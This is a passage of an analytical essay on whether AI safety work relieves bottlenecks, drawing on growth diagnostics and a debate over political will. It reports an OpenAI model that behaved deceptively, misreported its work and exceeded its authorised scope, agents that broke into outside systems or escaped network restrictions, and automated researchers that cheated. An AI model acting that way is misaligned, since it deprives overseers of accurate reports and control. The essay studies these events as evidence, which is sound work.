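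Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training from human feedback, defended that work in January 2023. He argued that researchers can hardly make progress on harder alignment problems without first putting the basic solutions into practice. He also thought human feedback had added little to companies' profits so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. In his view, companies would have adopted human feedback themselves as it became more important to them. He added that slowing progress for a while might make it faster and more abrupt later, when companies realised what their models could do. Christiano did not claim that all research on human feedback was beneficial.

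The InstructGPT results partly support both sides. OpenAI also tested models trained only to imitate good answers. People preferred these to GPT-3, which supports Christiano's view that chatbots would have become useful anyway. But they liked the models trained with human feedback better still, so the method improved on imitation alone. Neither result shows how much later a successful chatbot would have appeared without human feedback, which the critics would need to estimate.

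Wei Dai restates Christiano's case as a claim that people may have to align current models before they can learn to align much more capable ones. He questions how strong this dependence is and how promising the resulting methods are. He also asks whether researchers could work on even less legible problems, which might be safer and more valuable. But if the dependence is real, avoiding the legible problem only postpones the work that relies on solving it.

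### The model OpenAI did not release

Recent events at OpenAI provide some evidence about whether companies wait. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that on 28 September 2026 the company dropped its plan to release the model in October. Internal tests had found that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it was authorised to do without checking first.

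Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had also improved in being less likely to stop before finishing a task, but that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

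On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If this model took the place intended for GPT-6.1, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 was due. The release doesn't by itself show that OpenAI had fixed the faults, because the company could instead have contained them or decided that a smaller improvement was enough.

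The halt assumption has some support, because OpenAI cancelled a major release over problems that its own staff had found. But an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after its agents had broken into outside systems. It therefore had good commercial reasons to delay, and a company might not delay over a problem that customers would never notice.

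OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. Bloomberg reports that training resumed after the company cut off the models' internet access. This resembles the first half of Wei Dai's argument, because a legible problem stopped the work and a fix let it restart. Cutting off access makes another escape less likely, but it doesn't necessarily change what an agent would do if it found a way out.

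Other recognised dangers did not prevent the November release. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report, GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion Sol both reached OpenAI's "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Astra was also the company's first public model at the "high" level for speeding up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters. If this second-hand account is right, some legible problems delay a release only until the company has safeguards it considers adequate, and the release may then speed up AI development.

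### Alignment as a bottleneck to more capable AI

A safety problem can slow a company long before it has anything to release. Genewein and colleagues suggest that alignment difficulties may be a "direct bottleneck to capability development itself", because nobody can make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research.

For example, a company that wants AI agents to run its experiments has to trust the results they report. The automated alignment researchers occasionally cheated. A method that stopped agents from cheating would make them more useful for alignment research, but a company could also use it to automate work on more capable models.

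Better tests may have a similar double effect. Genewein and colleagues also list the difficulty of evaluating superhuman systems among the possible bottlenecks to AI progress, since developers need to measure a system's performance to improve it reliably. Safety researchers want the same evaluations to find out whether a system is dangerous.

The report suggests in one sentence of its research agenda that alignment may be a bottleneck, but it doesn't estimate how much alignment slows progress. The rest of the report assumes that people will solve alignment well enough. The suggestion makes Wei Dai's mechanism more plausible, because a company has an obvious reason to wait for AI researchers it can trust. But it doesn't show that alignment is the binding constraint today, since a shortage of data or computing power could matter more.

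### When relief does more harm than good

The effect of fixing a legible problem depends on what leaders would otherwise do. If they would deploy the system anyway, the fix makes it safer. If they would wait until the problem was fixed, the fault would never have reached a deployed system, and the fix mainly leads them to deploy sooner.

Let p be the chance that leaders would wait, B the risk that the fix removes if they would not, and L the extra risk from losing that waiting time:

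net benefit = (1 − p) × B − p × L

Suppose B is 2 percentage points, the wait would last ten months, and each month of work on illegible problems would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. L is then 1 percentage point, and the fix does harm on balance if the chance that leaders would wait is above two-thirds. If the wait would last only two months, L is 0.2 percentage points and the chance has to be above about 91 per cent.

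These invented numbers show why the length of the delay matters. A delay of at most seven weeks, like the one for GPT-6.2 Astra, would rarely be worth preserving for its own sake, but a series of such delays could matter more. Eight fixes that each saved seven weeks would bring the last system forward by about a year, provided the company could not have worked on them at the same time.

Removing a bottleneck does harm on balance only if other conditions also hold. If another constraint takes over as soon as the safety problem is fixed, deployment will hardly change. The fix must also arrive earlier than it would have without the researcher's help. This is doubtful when a fault is costing a company sales, because its own staff will be working on it, and an outsider who saves them a week changes little for better or worse.

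There must also still be an illegible problem that people need to solve before deployment. One commenter on Wei Dai's post thought that most of the philosophical questions could wait until after AGI arrives, as long as the AGI accepted correction. But the commenter added that somebody would then have to decide when and how to correct it, and that public pressure could lead them to replace right answers with wrong ones.

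Waiting also helps little if few people use the extra time to work on illegible problems, or if those people can make no progress until more capable systems exist. It has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. A less careful company may deploy first, and people go without whatever benefits the system would have brought.

Finally, the fix must do little to help with the illegible problems themselves. A method that makes agents report accurately what they have done could reveal dangers nobody was looking for, which might make leaders more cautious. But one that only teaches agents to write more reassuring reports could get the same model released just as quickly while making its dangers harder to see.

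## How to test a claimed bottleneck: the case of political will

Before relieving a bottleneck, people need to know whether it is the binding constraint and what else relieving it would change. Development economists face this problem with whole countries. A poor country may have bad roads, weak courts, expensive loans and too few engineers, and its government can fix only some of these. Growth diagnostics, a method for finding which constraint most limits a country's growth, is the most developed attempt to identify bottlenecks outside factories.

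### Why economists look for the binding constraint

*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) offers the method as an alternative to long lists of recommended reforms. Governments have limited staff and political support, so a long list doesn't help them decide where to begin. Some reforms also do harm if a government carries them out without other reforms.

The paper starts from distortions, such as taxes, bad rules and market failures, that stop a country from making the best use of its resources. The effect of reducing one distortion has two parts:

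total gain = direct gain + knock-on effects through other distortions

A country that taxes imports of both steel and cars can end up worse off if it cuts only the tax on steel. Its car makers can buy steel more cheaply, which is a direct gain. But the tax on imported cars already leads the country to make too many cars, and cheaper steel leads it to make even more. If the direct gain is worth 5 and the extra waste costs 7, the country ends up 2 worse off.

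Removing every distortion at once would avoid this problem, but no government could do it, and predicting all the knock-on effects is nearly as hard. Hausmann and colleagues therefore recommend the reforms with the largest direct gains, because knock-on effects are less likely to cancel a large gain than a small one. Suppose the knock-on effects could be anywhere between −6 and +6. A reform with a direct gain of 10 would leave the country at least 4 better off, whereas one with a direct gain of 2 could leave it 4 worse off. This is a good argument for working on bottlenecks even when nobody understands the whole system.

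The largest distortion need not be the binding constraint. A country might tax foreign borrowing heavily, but abolishing the tax would achieve little if businesses had nothing worth borrowing for. Similarly, the safety practice that AI companies neglect most may not be the one whose adoption would reduce risk most.

An analyst finds the binding constraint by working down a decision tree. She first asks whether investment is low because it earns too little, because investors can't keep enough of what it earns, or because finance is too expensive. If investors keep too little, she asks whether taxes, corruption or something else is the cause. She continues until she reaches something the government could change.

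### Four tests for a binding constraint

The 2005 paper did not explain exactly how to choose between branches of the tree. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, provided four tests, which the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency, now uses. Here they are for an analyst who suspects that unreliable electricity is holding a country back:

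1. The shadow price is high. Factories would pay far more than the normal price for another hour of reliable power.
2. The outcome moves when the constraint moves. Investment rises after a new power station opens and falls when blackouts become more common.
3. People go to lengths to get around the constraint. Firms run expensive diesel generators.
4. Those who depend on it least do best. Workshops that sew by hand grow, while aluminium smelters close.

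Ricardo Hausmann illustrates the last test with animals in the Sahara. Camels, which use little water, do well there, while hippos are very scarce. This suggests that a lack of water keeps other animals out.

Rodrik used this example to warn that successful firms may be the wrong ones to ask about a country's main problem, because they may have succeeded by not needing whatever is scarce. Hahn, discussing this warning in *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, was not fully convinced, since a camel in a desert probably still worries about water. Likewise, a firm that copes well with complicated labour laws may still name them as its main obstacle. Hahn suggested distinguishing constraints on existing firms from constraints that stop new firms from appearing, but noted that there was little data on firms' survival to show whether the two differ.

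None of the four tests is conclusive alone. For example, a firm might own a generator because a single blackout would ruin its frozen stock, even if blackouts are rare. According to *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022), analysts following the 2008 guide combine the results with their prior beliefs, using the logic of Bayes' theorem but usually without calculating the probabilities. A test is most informative when rival explanations predict different results.

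### Dixit and other critics

The economist Avinash Dixit accepted the aim of growth diagnostics but objected to its decision tree because it considers factors one at a time, whereas policymakers have to deal with many at once. *Evaluating recipes for development success* (Dixit, 2006) proposes listing the possible causes, estimating the probability of each, and comparing each cause's expected effects with what the country is experiencing. Lippolis reports that Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner agreed this was better in theory but kept the tree because it is easier to understand.

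Lippolis describes several other criticisms. Rodriguez asked why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two. In their own reports on individual countries, the method's inventors often recommend working on several constraints. The Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Guidelines for Conducting a Constraints Analysis* (2009) suggests concentrating on the two to four most important.

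Aghion and Durlauf pointed out that the method cannot handle a shortage of both supply and demand. A country with few engineers may also have few firms that want to hire one. Engineers' pay would then be ordinary, so the price test would not detect the shortage, even if training engineers and starting engineering firms together could transform the economy.

Felipe and Usui objected that the method assumes a country needs more investment to grow. They cited a study, co-written by Hausmann and Rodrik, in which higher investment did not predict faster growth. Some countries may do better by using their existing investment more efficiently.

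The method also focuses on what limits growth now and may miss constraints that will matter later. The UK's Department for International Development designed a broader method that considers long-term change and examines each part of the economy. But that method needs much more information and has no rule for deciding which constraint binds most.

Santos and Hani's *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* draws on fifteen years of work at Harvard's Growth Lab applying growth diagnostics to countries and regions. This long use shows that analysts find the method practical, but not how often their diagnoses were right.

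### The argument about political will

In *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, Rodrik urges development economists to stop promoting particular remedies and help decision-makers find the right one for their situation. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, does promote a remedy, but he begins with a diagnosis. In the essay he published in mid-2026, he names political will as AI safety's current bottleneck. He discloses that CeSIA does the kind of advocacy he recommends and tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

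Segerie argues that competition discourages companies from adopting existing safety practices, so governments would have to enforce them, and that officials won't do so until they understand the danger. He measures political will by how many influential people understand the danger, and estimates that between 100 and 1,000 people matter most. At least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums had not reached even the lowest of his stages of awareness.

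His evidence that good practices go unused includes ratings by SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 35 per cent. A company that adopted every good practice SaferAI found in the industry would score 59 per cent.

The 24-point gap between these scores supports Segerie, because at least one company already does each of the things that make up the gap. But the remaining 41 points are for things that no company does. Some may be well understood and merely inconvenient, and others may need more research. We can't tell from the score which are which, or how much each point would reduce risk.

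Another of Segerie's examples is requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen for dangerous sequences. Experts have recommended this for years, and it appears in the US government's AI Action Plan, but screening was still not compulsory when he wrote.

Segerie also argues that the field employs too few advocates. The director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, estimates that US AI governance has the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. Segerie would prefer equal numbers, or perhaps even three advocates per researcher. The present ratio doesn't show that either would be better. In the substitution formula with an elasticity of 1, an extra advocate would be worth 3.6 times as much as an extra researcher only if research and advocacy were equally important inputs.

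We can use Dixit's approach to assess how strongly unused practices support the diagnosis. The example below uses invented probabilities and, for simplicity, assumes there is exactly one main cause.

| Possible main cause | Probability beforehand | Chance of seeing good practices unused | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials do not want to act | 40% | 90% | 55% |
| Nobody knows what would work | 40% | 30% | 18% |
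| Officials want to act but lack staff or legal powers | 20% | 90% | 27% |

Unused practices make a lack of knowledge less likely, as Segerie argues. But they don't distinguish a lack of will from a lack of capacity, so a lack of will is still twice as likely as a lack of capacity, as it was before the evidence. To tell the two apart, an analyst could look at places that already have suitable laws and check whether regulators there have enough trained people to enforce them.

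### How much would more political will be worth?

The best available figures for the shadow-price test come from Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who debated the road trip with Wentworth. He compared several possible futures and tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent in one roughly like today, where perhaps ten people inside each AI company are trying to put safety measures in place. His tentative figure was about 7 per cent for a future in which governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI development down.

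He has since said the reduction would be significantly smaller and would depend heavily on how well governments carried out the agreement. Segerie now uses 19 per cent for the future with an agreement, based on a later scenario that defines it somewhat differently. That is still a reduction of 26 percentage points, which would make political will extremely valuable.

However, a shadow price is the gain from one more unit, and these figures compare two very different worlds. If 1,000 decision-makers each contributed equally to the 26 points, persuading one of them would reduce the risk by 0.026 points. But the gains may be very uneven. Persuading the first few hundred might achieve little, and persuading the next few could reduce the risk far more if that made enough of them to pass a law. Segerie thinks that every step towards stronger political effort helps, but Greenblatt's figures can't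 confirm this.

The figures also don't separate political will from research. An agreement is valuable partly because it gives researchers time to develop and apply safety methods, so it would be worth less if nobody did that research. Research can also reduce how much political will governments need. Segerie recommends building a shared library of safety tools that companies could adopt cheaply, and says that one research paper showing dangerous behaviour in AI models features in nearly all his presentations to policymakers. So, despite his essay's title, he wants certain kinds of research to continue because they help with the bottleneck he has identified.

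Some readers doubted that existing practices would be enough. Segerie replied that he was talking about the risks from current and near-future systems and did not claim that anyone knows how to align superintelligence. He added that measures such as incident reporting and outside testing would show when current methods were starting to fail. Another reader worried that future AI systems might keep learning after release, which could make today's tests much less useful. If so, a law requiring those tests might misdirect effort. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests that technical knowledge is a constraint, since the company had a strong reason to fix the model's behaviour and still cancelled its release.

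More political will could even do harm. Segerie discusses an argument by Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, that early regulation may lock in mistakes. Segerie thinks they disagree mainly because he expects AI to be much more dangerous than Ball does. To see why this matters, suppose a new rule is equally likely to be good or bad. A good rule removes a tenth of the takeover risk, and a bad one does as much damage as an extra percentage point of risk. If the risk starts at 45 per cent, the rule has an expected benefit of 1.75 points, but if it starts at 2 per cent, the rule has an expected harm of 0.4 points.

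Advocacy might also backfire by persuading people that AI is powerful without giving them anything useful to do about it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, worries that they may respond by joining the race to build it, as the founders of OpenAI did. Segerie accepts that this can happen but says advocates now have clear proposals to offer. His answer works only if officials hear and remember the proposal as well as the warning.

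### What happened when attention rose

About 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. Segerie reports that the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months. Yet screening of DNA orders was still voluntary. Something other than political attention may limit regulation, or attention may not yet have risen far enough. Only about three members had the deeper understanding that Segerie thinks is necessary.

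If the trend continued, half of Congress would have discussed these subjects by about autumn 2027. A small count that has grown quickly is a poor basis for a forecast, but anyone planning to spend two years becoming an advocate should consider that attention may rise without them. Segerie thinks it won't rise quickly enough on its own, and that advocates need to build relationships before a crisis so that officials know whom to trust during one.

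Events earlier in 2026 are a better test, because attention to one kind of risk rose suddenly while others received less. Anthropic's model Mythos made policymakers much more aware that AI could assist cyberattacks. An executive order followed, although it nearly failed and did not address biological risks or loss of control. The declaration from the G7 ministers' meeting covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but it also left out loss of control.

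Action on cyberattacks therefore followed attention to cyberattacks, as Segerie's diagnosis predicts. But a new AI model, Mythos, caused most of the change. Segerie concedes that Mythos and the White House meeting that followed may have done more to raise awareness of cyber risk than all civil-society organisations combined. This is better evidence that political will is scarce than that more advocates are the way to increase it.

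Advocacy can also increase political will. In Canada, one person working for the campaign group ControlAI persuaded a cross-party group of MPs to sign a statement on superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. Hearings may help politicians understand a risk, but they do not oblige a company to do anything.

The incidents of July to September 2026 put the companies themselves under pressure. OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release, but these actions are weak evidence about political will because the company also had commercial reasons to act and could decide for itself when the danger had passed.

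Binding rules would be stronger evidence if governments adopted them in response to the incidents. The European Union was due to start enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers had set that timetable two years earlier. A voluntary agreement would be weaker evidence than a law but stronger than a company's own pause. It would show that companies felt pressure to make a promise, but they could abandon that promise once the pressure eased.

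### Getting around a lack of will

People who want safer AI already put considerable effort into approaches that don't depend on government action. Some join AI companies to influence them from inside, and outside evaluators test models with the companies' permission. Segerie also suggests encouraging employees to pressure chief executives, who can often speak directly to heads of state.

He describes a less obvious workaround among advocates. About ten civil-society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. The final text did not name a single specific risk, because the organisations feared that officials would stop reading if they disagreed with one. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own submission. The others had accepted a much weaker message to get a hearing, which is the sort of compromise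 that the workaround test is meant to identify.

The test also points to a shortage of technical knowledge. OpenAI cut off its models' internet access because it did not yet have agents it could trust to use the internet safely. Safeguards that contain an untrustworthy system are burdensome substitutes for knowing how to build a trustworthy one. The test therefore suggests that will and knowledge are both scarce, but it does not show which matters more.

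### Which safety work thrives?

If political will is the bottleneck, the safety measures that need it least should progress fastest. This seems to be true. Companies adopted training from human feedback without any law because it made their products better. Measures with less commercial appeal, such as reporting incidents and letting outsiders inspect how a company trains its models, have progressed much more slowly.

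But commercial value could explain this pattern even if there were no shortage of political will, because companies would probably still adopt profitable measures first. A better test would compare the adoption of similar safety measures in countries whose governments care about AI risk to different degrees, preferably countries where the same companies operate.

Technical work shows a similar pattern. Automated researchers made rapid progress on failures that already had public tests, while the fictional researcher Alice gave up trying to get AI systems to reveal what they know. If her experience is typical, the research that advances is the kind that needs the least new understanding. In the Sahara example, this would be like finding that the surviving animals needed little water and also little shade, so an observer could not tell which shortage kept other animals out.

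Hahn's distinction between existing and new firms also applies here, because a survey of existing organisations would include few advocates. Segerie knows of fewer than five core AI safety organisations that spend part of their time on the United Nations, and perhaps five people who meet policymakers and journalists in France. Their scarcity could mean that advocacy is neglected, that it is hard to fund, or that earlier attempts failed. Segerie doesn't know why funders turned down the Center for AI Policy, whose strategy he thought was sound.

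### Checks before committing to a bottleneck

The four tests give political will a reasonable claim to be one of the binding constraints on AI safety. They don't show that it is the only one, or that a particular researcher should become an advocate. Anyone making that decision, or a similar decision about grantmakers or computing power, can check several things first:

1. Estimate the second constraint and the lead time. If governments decided to act next month, they might quickly run short of trained regulators, or of ways to verify that other countries were keeping an agreement. Segerie thinks basic verification methods are already good enough to start with. A person who needs two years to become useful should ask what will be scarce by then.
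2. Ask whose system the claim describes. Segerie draws mainly on two years of work with European and international institutions, and says he knows less about the United States. His experience is better evidence for someone choosing a job in Brussels than for someone choosing one in Washington.
3. Look for constraints missing from the list. A choice between political will and research leaves out enforcement staff and agreement among advocates. More than 200 of the 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI called for "red lines", but advocates have yet to unite behind a single request. Someone should also ask whether removing a rule or an approval step would help.
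4. State what the output is for. Segerie proposes judging advocacy by how many minds it changes. A minister who becomes convinced that AI is powerful might respond by paying for a faster national AI programme. If the purpose is to reduce risk, it would be better to count specific duties that governments adopt and companies obey.
5. Try a small amount of relief before making a large commitment. A researcher could spend a month helping an advocacy organisation with 20 officials of similar rank. The organisation would meet ten of them, chosen at random, and leave the other ten until later. Three months afterwards, it could compare how many in each group had asked for a briefing or proposed a relevant rule. Twenty officials are too few for a precise answer, but the trial would cost far less than a change of career. Segerie warns that a single meeting usually achieves almost nothing, so the trial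 should include several.
6. Set a date for looking again, and write down beforehand what would change the decision. An advocate could choose a date six months away and decide to return to research if officials had become interested but kept asking technical questions that nobody could answer.
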